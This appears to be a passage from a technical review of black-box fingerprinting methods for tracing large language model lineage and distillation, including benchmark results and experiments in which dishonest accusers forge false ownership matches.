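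Shao and colleagues think the most probable reason is that instruction-tuned models answer more consistently, while base models produce more random and varied text. This is plausible, but the make-up of the benchmark could also produce much of the gap. When the reference model is instruction-tuned, 13 of its 19 to 25 related suspects have exactly the same weights, compared with only one when it is a base model. The task is therefore easier for instruction-tuned models even if their answers are no more distinctive. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the results on modified copies alone.

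### What the benchmark leaves open

LeaFBench includes only open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, so its results don't show whether larger commercial models are easier or harder to tell apart. It does include some unrelated models that could plausibly resemble each other, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, or the two sizes of Qwen2.5.

A more serious limitation is that none of the three published black-box methods was designed to trace lineage. The equality test is meant to report a fine-tuned copy as different, so its chance-level score on fine-tuned models is not a failure at its intended task. The fourth method is a deliberately simple baseline. The results are good evidence that an owner shouldn't use these methods to trace lineage, but much weaker evidence that no method could trace it from a model's answers.

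### Estimating how answers change

LeaFBench's first author also led the work on ZeroPrint, a method designed for lineage and first posted in October 2025. In the ZeroPrint paper, *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the gradient, the rate at which a model's answers change as the question changes, retains more information about the model's weights than the answers do. They prove this for a single artificial neuron under a simplifying approximation, but a full LLM is far more complicated. A black-box tester also has to estimate the gradient from the model's answers. The estimate can't contain more information than those answers, so any advantage must come from choosing better questions or summarising the answers better.

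ZeroPrint starts with two unfinished pieces of computer code and makes four variants of each by replacing some words with similar ones. It asks the model to complete each of the ten versions 20 times, which makes 200 queries. It then converts the questions and answers into vectors and, for each original question, looks for the matrix J that minimises

Σ ‖Δy − JΔx‖² + α‖J‖²

where Δx is the change in the question, Δy is the resulting change in the average answer, and the sum runs over the four variants. The last term keeps the entries of J small, because there is far too little data to determine them all. The vectors have 768 components, so J has 589,824 entries to estimate from four observed changes. The average of the two matrices is the fingerprint, and the score is the correlation between the fingerprints of two models.

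This gives an AUC of 0.720 on LeaFBench and a true positive rate of 36.6% at 1% false positives. The improvement over TRAP's AUC of 0.712 is smaller than the variation between runs. Using 14 variants of each question instead of four raises the AUC to 0.778 but requires many more queries. Of the five kinds of question compared, code completion gave the highest AUC and the question-answering set TruthfulQA gave the lowest, 0.622. This comparison also used LeaFBench, so if the team chose code completion because of it, the headline result is slightly too high.

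ZeroPrint is the one newer method here with a clear independent check. Han and colleagues ran it again on LeaFBench and got almost the same AUC, 0.721, but a lower true positive rate of 32.0%. Their own method, SetPrint, also uses 200 responses per model. It subtracts the average change from each change before comparing the two models, which removes the part of a model's response that is common to all alterations. SetPrint reached an AUC of 0.776 and a true positive rate of 40.3%, so it still missed about 60% of related pairs. When Han and colleagues shuffled the changes so that the two models' responses to the same misspelling were no longer paired, the AUC fell to 0.494, which shows that the signal depends on how the models react to particular misspellings.

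### Small preferences between words

LLMPrint, the method of Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, has far better results on a different collection of models. It asks a model to output a random word and adds a suffix tuned so that the reference model slightly prefers one of two words, such as "cat" over "dog". Independently trained models have no particular reason to share the preference. For each of 300 word pairs, the owner searches for the suffix that minimises

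−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻| + β max(0, log Σ exp(z) − z⁺)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores that the reference model gives to the preferred word and the other word, and σ converts the difference between them to a number from 0 to 1. The first term rewards a preference for the chosen word, and the second keeps that preference small, because a small preference is more specific to one model. The third term sums over all the other words the model could produce and keeps them from displacing the pair. The numbers α and β set the balance between the terms.

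If the suspect's interface shows word probabilities, the tester can read each preference directly. If it gives only answers, the tester asks each of the 300 questions 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries per suspect, and counts which word comes up more often. The score is the share of the 300 preferences that agree with the reference model's. To set the threshold, Hu and colleagues measured this share for 13 unrelated models that they didn't use in the main test. They set it 1.64 standard deviations above the average, which about 5% of unrelated models would exceed if the scores followed a bell curve.

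The LLMPrint tests used five reference models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized suspects from Hugging Face. Using answers alone, LLMPrint recognised 86.7% to 96.1% of the fine-tuned copies and 81.2% to 98.4% of the quantized ones, depending on the reference model. It wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated suspects and usually none. With word probabilities, its true positive rates were 87.5% to 96.7%. It also recognised 64 of 70 merged models containing Llama 3 8B, and did about as well on two larger reference models, with 14 and 20 billion parameters.

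The false positive rates are less certain than the number of suspects suggests. The unrelated suspects for each of the five reference models all descend from the other four, so hundreds of them amount to far fewer independent trials. It is also hard to explain why the false positive rate for Llama 3 rose to 9.3% when the researchers asked each question 200 times instead of 100. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental agreement, but more answers should give a better estimate of each preference, and the false positive rate was zero with exact probabilities. The threshold therefore seems sensitive to how the tester collects the answers.

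Hu and colleagues say that LLMPrint mainly misses copies whose general abilities have badly deteriorated. This fits the results for Mistral when LLMPrint used answers alone. The fine-tuned copies it missed had lost an average of 22 percentage points on whichever of three standard benchmarks they did worst on. Deterioration is a less convincing explanation for the other four reference models, whose missed copies lost an average of less than 9 points on the same measure. It fits two of those four better when LLMPrint uses word probabilities, because the copies it then missed lost an average of about 14 points for Llama 3 and 12.5 for SmolLM2, the smallest reference model.

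### Comparing the designers' results

*Stemma*, published in 2026, also reports strong results on its own collection. It uses multiple-choice questions to which the reference model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. In one example, the reference model is Qwen2.5-7B. On 40 randomly chosen questions, its instruction-tuned version picked the same option as the reference model 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

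| Method | Tested on | What it needs from the reference model | Related models matched | Unrelated models matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPrint | LeaFBench | Answers | 36.6% (32.0% when rerun) | 1% |
| SetPrint | LeaFBench | Answers | 40.3% | 1% |
| LLMPrint | 693 suspects, five families | Weights | 81.2% to 98.4% | 0 to 1.5% |
| *Stemma* | 770 pairs from 56 published models | Word scores | 87.8% | 1% |

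The two methods with high scores both require access to the reference model's internals to select queries. An owner has that access, but a customer auditing a closed commercial model doesn't. Access doesn't guarantee a high score, since TRAP also uses it and still does badly on LeaFBench. LLMPrint also uses 150 times as many queries as ZeroPrint or SetPrint.

LLMPrint's suspects have modified weights but no added system prompts or retrieved documents. LeaFBench also includes suspects with those additions, although its results suggest that modified weights make identification harder. A rough comparison is possible because both evaluations use Mistral 7B as a reference model. In LeaFBench, the best black-box AUC for the Mistral base model is TRAP's 0.707. In its own evaluation, LLMPrint's AUC is 0.959 for fine-tuned suspects and 0.989 for quantized ones. A gap that large probably reflects a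 better method and not only easier suspects, but confirming this would require testing both methods on the same models.

Hu and colleagues ran TRAP and LLMmap on their own suspect models. With Llama 3 as the reference model, TRAP matched 59.6% of fine-tuned copies and 50.0% of unrelated models. LLMmap matched 33.3% of quantized copies but 56.3% of unrelated models. Like LeaFBench's results, these indicate that neither test is reliable for establishing lineage. They don't allow a fair ranking of the tests, because no owner would use a threshold at which half of unrelated models match, and TRAP might have done better with a stricter one.

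The LeaFBench figures are true positive rates at 1% false positives, measured with whichever threshold produces that error rate on the benchmark itself. An owner facing a new suspect model couldn't know that threshold. Hu and colleagues' test was harder in this respect because they fixed their threshold using other models. There appears to be no full independent replication of LLMPrint or *Stemma*, and no newer shared benchmark seems to have replaced LeaFBench, which Han and colleagues still used in 2026.

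Testing on new models with a fixed threshold can overturn a promising result. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examined whether the number of tokens an endpoint counts in a prompt reveals the model's family, and found that this test failed on data set aside in advance. Token counts can show that two endpoints split and package text in the same way, but unrelated models can also do this. Hu and colleagues checked for a related problem by repeating part of their experiment with only words that both Llama 3 and Mistral treat as a single token. Using answers alone, LLMPrint still recognised 94.4% of the fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 and 88.3% of those of Mistral, so its results don't seem to come only from differences in how models split text.

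## Evidence that unrelated models can behave alike

Models can have several traits in common, such as the way they split text into tokens, without sharing any weights. Developers collect much of the same text from the web, use the same public datasets and train on one another's outputs, so their models can unintentionally come to resemble each other. Some of this resemblance could mislead a fingerprint test, but researchers who look for differences between models also find them easily.

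### Why separately developed models resemble each other

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most developers' training sets overlap heavily and often include Wikipedia, the programming forum Stack Overflow and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If a mistake is widespread in those sources, models from several developers can learn it. A fingerprint made of factual errors could then produce a false match, because an unrelated model might give the same wrong answer.

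Training models on the same instruction dataset, a collection of example requests and replies, mainly affects their style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, a public set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier trained to tell the two models' answers apart was right 96.5% of the time without the shared training and 59.8% with it, where guessing would give 50%. A fingerprint based on writing style could easily match the two models by mistake, even though their weights came from different developers.

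Training on UltraChat also means training on another model's outputs. A developer can do this unintentionally by collecting web pages where people have posted chatbot conversations. These conversations include what chatbots say about themselves, so training on them could mislead a method like LLMmap, which queries a model about its developer and its last update.

A developer can also train a new model from scratch with a public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Sharing a tokenizer would produce false matches in fingerprints that rely on token counts, but it wouldn't by itself make the models' answers alike.

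Preference training, in which developers train a model on judgements of which answers are better, may have a similar effect. If judges at different companies like the same kinds of answer, the companies' models will tend towards the same safe choices. This would make fingerprints less reliable when they are based on a free choice, such as picking a random number or naming a poet.

However, the later stages of training may give each model a more recognisable style, even if they also narrow the range of ideas. Sun and colleagues' classifier told the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen apart 97.8% of the time, but the base versions only 81.7% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the base models received different prompts.

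### How much answers overlap across developers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They converted the answers into vectors and measured cosine similarity. The average similarity between two different models' answers to the same question ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, averaged 0.81, and both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when describing a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on synthetic text as possible causes, but they didn't test either.

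These averages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Random pairs of answers to different questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers on the same topic would score higher. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified different ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. So an average of 0.71 between two developers' models is no higher than one would expect from different ideas about the same topic.

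Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some effect remains. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8 under one sampling method, two to three times the share that Schaeffer and colleagues found among pairs expressing different ideas. This shows that models repeat themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether different developers' models converge.

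Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence of overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Among the 43 models from the earlier study, the share was 90.2%. A fingerprint based on the river metaphor would match almost every model. People have long compared time to a river, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Neither team reports how often people give this answer to the same request.

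Another measurement by Jiang and colleagues shows that answers overlap across models but still cluster by model. For each question, they pooled all 1,250 answers and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, these came from about 8 models. If the models' answers never overlapped, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were indistinguishable, the 50 answers would come from about 22.

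### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on many questions because both are right, so shared mistakes are better evidence of similarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
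|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The last column is calculated as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen. But some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than the column shows. The averages also include pairs that share a developer or an architecture.

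Kim and colleagues used a regression to separate these influences. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company would add 2.2 percentage points to that rate, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average would add 13.5. Two strong models from rival companies can therefore agree on more of their errors than two average models from one company. The comparison set for an error-based fingerprint should include unrelated models that are about as capable as the reference model.

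One pair on HELM is much more alike than this pattern would predict. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and chose the same wrong option on all but about four of them (99.87% agreement). By comparison, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which builds on the other's language model, agreed on 97% of their shared errors. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. An undisclosed relationship or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records could explain the result, but the answers alone can't show which.

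### From similarity to a false match rate

These studies measure similarity, not how often a fingerprint test would wrongly match two models, and an average similarity can't be converted into that rate. Suppose a test uses 40 questions that both models get wrong, and declares a match if they choose the same wrong option on at least 36. If every unrelated pair had a 60% chance of agreeing on each question, independently of the other questions, the test would wrongly match only about 1 pair in 35,000. But if a few pairs agreed almost every time, as the Google and Writer models do, the test would match those pairs on nearly every run, even if the average across all pairs were still 60%.

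Good fingerprints also avoid typical questions, as *Stemma* does, so their false match rates should be lower than the leaderboard averages might suggest.

To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would need to run the fingerprint tests on models that share no weights, using a match threshold fixed in advance. Pairs that share the most errors would be especially useful to test. Measuring the false-match rate separately for pairs with a common tokenizer, instruction dataset or teacher (the model whose outputs they were trained on) would show which similarities cause false matches.

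### Evidence that models remain distinguishable

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five commercial chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Given a single new answer, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time. A version trained and tested on answers with their words shuffled was still right 88.9% of the time, so much of the difference lies in which words a model uses. For instance, ChatGPT often uses "certainly", and Claude often uses "according to the text".

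This was a closed-set test, and the classifier had more trouble telling close relatives apart. On four sizes of Qwen2.5, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. However, it distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time, even though the second was made from the first. A clear difference in style is therefore poor evidence that two models are unrelated.

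The same study shows that a classifier can misattribute text when the true source isn't among its options. A classifier trained on both ChatGPT and Grok told them apart 97.7% of the time. But when Sun and colleagues left Grok out of a classifier's training and then gave it Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT, the closest of the available options.

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found similar differences in ordinary conversation. A second AI model talked with six target models about customer service, negotiation and similar topics. A simple classifier using word patterns and features such as punctuation identified the target from a few turns 98% of the time. It also distinguished the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 95% accuracy. This too was a closed-set test, and none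 of the six was a fine-tuned copy of another.

White and colleagues also built a test for whether two conversations came from the same combination of model and system prompt, without needing a list of candidates. Its AUC was 0.77 for a single pair of conversations. But the "different" pairs in that experiment used the same model with different system prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the test would recognise an unseen model.

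Models can be alike on average and still be easy to tell apart, because a classifier needs only a few consistent differences. *Machine individuality* (2026) separates shared from individual patterns in models' ratings of words. The shared part explained 32.1% of the variation, more than any other component. Each model also departed from the consensus in its own way, and the best predictor of its departures on one rating scale was its own departures on other scales. A fingerprint should therefore work better if it removes what most models share.

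### Distillation separates behaviour from weights

Distillation is the hardest case because a model can get its weights from one developer and much of its behaviour from another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with its Qwen weights and its training on R1's answers, is a public example. DeepSeek disclosed both sources, but suppose another company had made the same model secretly. Whether the resulting model "matches" Qwen or R1 would depend on the question:

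| Question about the new model | Qwen2.5 14B | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have the same weights? | No | No |
| Does it descend from those weights? | Yes | No |
| Did the company train it on that model's answers? | No | Yes |
| Would it satisfy a customer who paid for that exact model? | No | No |

A match with R1 would be false if DeepSeek claimed that the company had copied R1's weights, but correct if it claimed that the company had trained on R1's answers. A test that reports only "derived" does not show which of these happened, so it cannot settle the dispute. The black-box tests on LeaFBench could barely detect even inherited weights.

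Another experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how strongly training data can shape behaviour. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, although both started with identical weights. The researchers conclude that each copy kept characteristics of its teacher, but the accuracy shows only that the copies differed. A more direct test would train the classifier on the two teachers' answers and check whether it matched each copy to the right teacher.

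### Detecting a teacher from its student

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the teachers of student models by comparing their answers. They trained small models on answers from three teachers (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B) and kept the 19 students that improved. For each student, the test had to choose the teacher from those three and one decoy. Comparing answers by sentence embeddings identified the correct teacher for all seven Llama students, but for only one of the six Qwen3 students and none of the six GPT-OSS students. Overall, this method chose the wrong model for 11 of the 19 students.

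Their own method compares the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher's answer y, it calculates

f = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, a measure of how unexpected a model finds the text. S is the student and R is the earlier version. A high f means that training made this teacher's answers much more predictable to the student. The subtraction matters because some teachers write text that almost any model finds easy to predict.

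This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. It also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models, six of them made by DeepSeek, that were trained on R1's answers. In one experiment, the signal appeared after as few as 32 training examples, so a correct identification doesn't show that the student learned much from its teacher.

The method needs more than ordinary black-box access. The tester must have the earlier version of the model and the teacher's full reasoning, and the student's interface must report the probability the student assigns to text the tester supplies. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the success rate on the published models fell from 100% to zero. This is a serious problem when the teacher is a commercial model whose reasoning is hidden. An unusual prompt format during training also reduced correct identifications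 to two out of four students.

Choosing a teacher from a list is also easier than deciding whether the teacher is on the list at all. For the harder task, Rawat and colleagues measured how far the best candidate's score was ahead of the runner-up's, and required a clear lead on two sets of questions. They tested each student once with its teacher on the list and once without:

| What was new to the test | Teacher detected when listed | Wrong teacher named when the real one was missing |
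|---|---|---|
| The student | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The test missed six of Llama's seven students in both cases. With an unfamiliar teacher, it detected a listed teacher 68% of the time and named a wrong one 26% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 2.6. Even no wrong names in 19 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. Every student in the experiment had a teacher, so these figures don't show how often the test would name a teacher for a model that wasn't distilled from anything.

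Another test in the same study did flag some undistilled models. OpenAI's o1 uses unusual Unicode characters, and students trained on its answers assign those characters a higher probability. Rawat and colleagues measured this effect in four such students and in nine models that they had no reason to think were distilled from o1. The effect was statistically significant in all four students, but also in three of the nine other models, all from Google's Gemma 3 family. It was larger in the students (at least 0.057, compared with at most 0.037), so its size separated the two groups better than its statistical significance did.

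Other approaches make distillation easier to detect by giving the tester more information. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) adjust the teacher's word choices so that any model trained on its answers will pick up a detectable signal. This planted fingerprint can't reveal distillation from answers the teacher gave before its owner adopted the scheme.

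### Why a model may name the wrong maker

A model learns how to answer questions about who made it from its training text, which may contain many more conversations with ChatGPT than descriptions of the new model. Unless the developer trains it to give the right name during fine-tuning, or supplies the name in a system prompt, it may repeat the name that appeared most often in that context.

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), Li, Zhuang and colleagues put 77 questions about identity to 27 models and found that 7 showed "identity confusion". The term covers naming the wrong maker and other errors, such as claiming a false relationship with another company. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. The prompts were designed to extract hidden instructions, so this result doesn't show how often such claims occur in normal use.

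Li and colleagues argue that the confused models' claims were hallucinations, not signs of copying, because the models' outputs differed in features such as how often they used different parts of speech. This is weak evidence against copying, since a fine-tuned copy can also write differently from the original. However, the wrong name doesn't strongly suggest copying either, because a model could learn it from public web pages even if its developer never used the named company's model.

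A model's correct answer about who developed it is also unreliable evidence of where its weights came from, because a developer can change what the model says about its origin. Users had reported that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it consistently named iFlytek.

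## Experiments in which an accuser manufactures a false match

Unrelated models sometimes agree by accident. For example, most chatbots compare time to a river. A dishonest accuser can search for such agreement and present it as proof of copying. Liu and colleagues tried this on image classifiers, models that assign a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture. They tested six methods of proving ownership. With a moderate standard of proof, every method wrongly identified unrelated models as stolen, and one of those models belonged to Amazon.

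Unlike the dishonest hosts that Zhang and colleagues consider, an accuser doesn't control the suspect model and can only choose the questions.

### The accuser, the suspect and the judge

The accuser submits a set of test images, each paired with a wrong label that the accuser's own model gives it. A judge then runs the suspect model on the same images. A model's score is the share of images to which it gives the expected wrong label.

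The judge accepts the claim if both models score above a threshold and the accuser had the evidence first. To prove the date, the accuser publishes a timestamped commitment, which is a short code computed from the model, the images and the labels. The code doesn't reveal the evidence, but it won't match if the accuser later changes the evidence.

Most of the ownership tests that Liu and colleagues surveyed don't mention timestamps. The researchers added a timestamp requirement to make false claims harder. The accuser has to finish the evidence before the suspect model exists, and so can't study it and prepare images that fool that model alone.

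An accuser can still make false claims by using transferable adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model err. It often causes the same mistake in other models trained for the same task, even if their designs and training images differ. An accuser can therefore commit to images today that will fool a rival's model next year.

Nils Lukas and two co-authors proposed a fingerprint meant to avoid this problem. An honest owner searches for images that fool the reference model and its copies but not independently trained models. A dishonest accuser ignores the second condition. The judge receives only the finished images and can't tell from them whether the accuser followed the procedure.

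Forging the evidence took little computing time. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, Liu and colleagues trained ten extra models to help them find images that fool many models at once. Training took 18 minutes per model and making the images took another 14 minutes, so the whole job needed a little over three hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to train the accuser's own model. The accuser also needs training data similar to the suspect's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on rare or private data may be safer, but they didn't test this.

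### The judge's threshold

The judge has to set the threshold before receiving any claim, and Liu and colleagues consider three ways to do so. The judge can train several independent models and use the highest score among them, make several copies of a reference model and use the lowest score among those, or average those two scores.

The independent models usually give a low threshold, which can lead to a false accusation against an innocent developer, while the copies give a high one, which lets a thief evade detection by slightly altering a stolen copy. Liu and colleagues consider the average of the two the most sensible choice in practice.

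The results for the Lukas fingerprint are in percent. The suspect in each row is an unrelated model. In the first two rows, its structure and training images both differ from those of the accuser's model.

| Test images | Threshold from independent models | Average threshold | Threshold from copies | Score of the unrelated suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Ten classes from ImageNet | 14.0 | 30.0 | 46.0 | 72.6 |
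| Faces (Amazon Rekognition) | 21.0 | 28.5 | 36.0 | 68.4 |

On CIFAR-10 with honestly made images, no independent model scored above 28% and no copy scored below 87%, so the judge would have good reason to trust a threshold of 57.5%. But on the accuser's images, the unrelated model scored 94.3%, higher than the lowest-scoring real copy. If the judge raised the threshold enough to clear that model, some real copies would also escape.

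The calibration fails because the judge measured the false positive rate by testing innocent models on honestly made images. That rate doesn't apply to images the accuser selected to cause false positives.

### Amazon Rekognition and the claims that failed

Liu and colleagues tested Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features in photographs, without any knowledge of its design or training data. They trained their own model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and used that model to prepare 100 test images. Rekognition gave the expected wrong answer to 68.4% of them, above the strictest threshold of 36.0% for the Lukas fingerprint.

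Amazon might also have trained on CelebA, which would mean the two models shared some data. Liu and colleagues checked this with dataset inference, which looks for signs that a model has learned from particular data. The score was 0.0 without any forgery, so there was probably little or no overlap.

They write in their abstract that the false claims "always succeed", which is true of the average threshold but not of the strictest one. The false claims failed against Blind Watermark, a planted fingerprint, because all the judge's copies scored 100%, while unrelated models reached 99.0% on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on ImageNet. However, a judge who requires 100% would also clear a thief whose copy missed a single image.

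Liu and colleagues name this as the only exception, but their figures contain another, for DAWN, which plants a fingerprint by altering some of the answers a model gives its customers. On CIFAR-10, an unrelated model with a different structure and training data scored 69.3%, below DAWN's strictest threshold of 76.0%. The strictest threshold for the Lukas fingerprint on CIFAR-10 also held when the accuser's own model was only 80% accurate, compared with 86.3% for the suspect. At the average threshold, an accuser whose model was 75% accurate could defeat all six tests.

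Some of the successful claims aren't very informative, because the test was already unreliable when the accuser was honest. Under dataset inference, independent CIFAR-10 models scored as high as 90.0 and copies as low as 72.8, so an accuser could have obtained a false match without forging anything.

### Tests that compare whole outputs

The tests above mostly count shared mistakes. *FIT-Print* extends the attack to tests that compare the full outputs of two classifiers and treat a small distance as a match. For these tests, the accuser wants unusually easy images, which any competent model will label correctly and with great confidence, making the outputs almost identical.

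The experiments covered three such tests on pictures of dog breeds and flowers. Only ModelDiff gave a clear result. On the dog pictures, the average distance between unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. On the flower pictures, unrelated models also ended up with a smaller average distance than real copies.

*FIT-Print* treats all three tests as vulnerable, but the evidence is weaker for Zest and SAC. For Zest, the distance on the dog pictures fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the copies' average of 0.095. For SAC, the distance hardly changed, from 0.080 to 0.078. Copies averaged 0.079, so SAC couldn't tell copies from other models to begin with.

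### Forged claims against language models

There is much less evidence for LLMs. No published experiment appears to have tested TRAP, ProFLingo or LLMPrint the way Liu and colleagues tested image fingerprints, by committing to dishonest queries in advance and measuring how often unrelated models match.

There are reasons to expect a similar weakness in language-model fingerprints. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes TRAP and LLMPrint as adaptations of the adversarial examples used on classifiers. *iSeal* (2025) warns that anyone with access to a model's interface can extract similar features and falsely claim ownership. An accuser could also skip the precautions in an honest procedure, such as ProFLingo's exclusion of words linked to the wrong answer, unless the judge checks.

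*SELF* reports the nearest measurement, a forged claim against HuRef, the weight-comparison method that did well on LeaFBench. The version of HuRef attacked also depends on a text that the tester feeds into both models. The hypothetical accuser owns Llama 2 7B and wants to claim Qwen1.5 7B, an unrelated model. An automated search for a suitable text raised the measured similarity between the two from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

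This is strong evidence that the choice of input can create a false match between LLMs, but HuRef isn't a black-box test. The search for the input also used both models, so the accuser could not have run it before Qwen1.5 existed. A rule that the evidence must predate the suspect model would have excluded this match.

*SELF* also shows how much an accuser might gain by choosing among ordinary datasets. It compares Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models using REEF, which measures the similarity of models' internal activity. The scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 on questions from TruthfulQA, but from 0.59 to 0.68 on SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment. *SELF* concludes that an accuser could pick the dataset that gives the desired result. A judge would still have to accept a score well below those of the real derivatives of Llama 2 listed in the same paper, which are all at least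 0.93. REEF also needs access to the models' internals.

LLMs may be easier or harder to claim falsely than classifiers, depending on which questions the judge allows. A classifier with ten labels can give only nine wrong answers to a question, so two classifiers can easily make the same mistake. An LLM can answer with any text, so an unrelated model should rarely give the preselected, unlikely answer that *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* requires. But if the judge allows ordinary questions, the accuser needs no optimisation, because LLMs already give the same answers to many of them.

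### Evidence that the judge checks or creates

The simplest defence against that kind of claim is to put the accuser's questions to models with no connection to the accuser. If they also give the "identifying" answers, the judge can reject the evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train these comparison models. Training them would be far too expensive for large LLMs, but the judge could use published models from other developers.

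*RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines this check with a timestamp. Its fingerprints are LLM prompts made of very improbable token sequences. Before releasing a model, the developer publishes a hash of each prompt and its answer, a short code that commits the developer to that pair. In a dispute, the developer reveals one of the pairs and confirms that unrelated models don't give the same answer.

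Comparison models expose questions that work on nearly every model, and the timestamp prevents the accuser from tailoring questions to a particular suspect. Neither precaution rules out questions that happen to work on the suspect but not on the comparison models. An accuser might find some by studying earlier models from the same company, though this seems to be untested. A false match could also arise if the accuser lets the committed pair appear on the public web, because a rival's model could learn the answer from its training data.

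An accuser who can bring many disputes may also learn how the judge's comparison models behave and prepare evidence that avoids detection. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that the judge limit the number of claims or charge for them.

Alternatively, the judge can create the test inputs, so that the accuser cannot choose them. The accuser commits only to the model, and the judge fingerprints it if a dispute arises. Honest owners then don't have to prepare fingerprints they never use. However, the accuser has to hand over the whole model, and the judge needs the skill and computing power to fingerprint it. The approach also works poorly for planted fingerprints, because the judge would have to choose the inputs before the release of every model, including the many that are never disputed.

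In principle, an accuser could instead supply a cryptographic proof that they followed the correct procedure. For a fingerprint, the proof would also have to cover the model's training, since an accuser could manipulate the model so that the correct procedure yields misleading inputs. Liu and colleagues think such a proof would take an overwhelming amount of computation. Manipulating the model might also make inputs that the judge creates misleading, so the judge would still be wise to test them on unrelated models.

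An innocent developer who fears false claims can train a model to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the unrelated model's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times longer. The protection is also incomplete, because a score of 32.5% would still be above the average threshold of 29.0% for one of the planted fingerprints.

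### Restricting the accuser's choice of answers

Another defence, from *FIT-Print*, limits which answers can count as evidence. The owner registers a target pattern, such as a logo of 256 black or white squares, and adjusts the test images until the reference model's outputs reproduce it. A suspect model matches if it gets at most 80 squares wrong. If each square were a coin toss, an unrelated model would do that well about once in a billion attempts.

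The test matched all 48 copies and none of the unrelated models in 144 comparisons, but the experiments covered only four original models and their copies. When the researchers acted as a dishonest accuser and optimised the images on unrelated models too, the error rates hardly changed. *SELF* objects that targeted adversarial examples can still transfer, though less easily.

The coin-toss calculation also depends on the target. In one version of the method, a square is white when a small change to an image barely affects the model's output. If the change is small enough, this is true of almost any model, so matching an all-white target would prove nothing. The judge therefore has to approve the target pattern as well as check its date.

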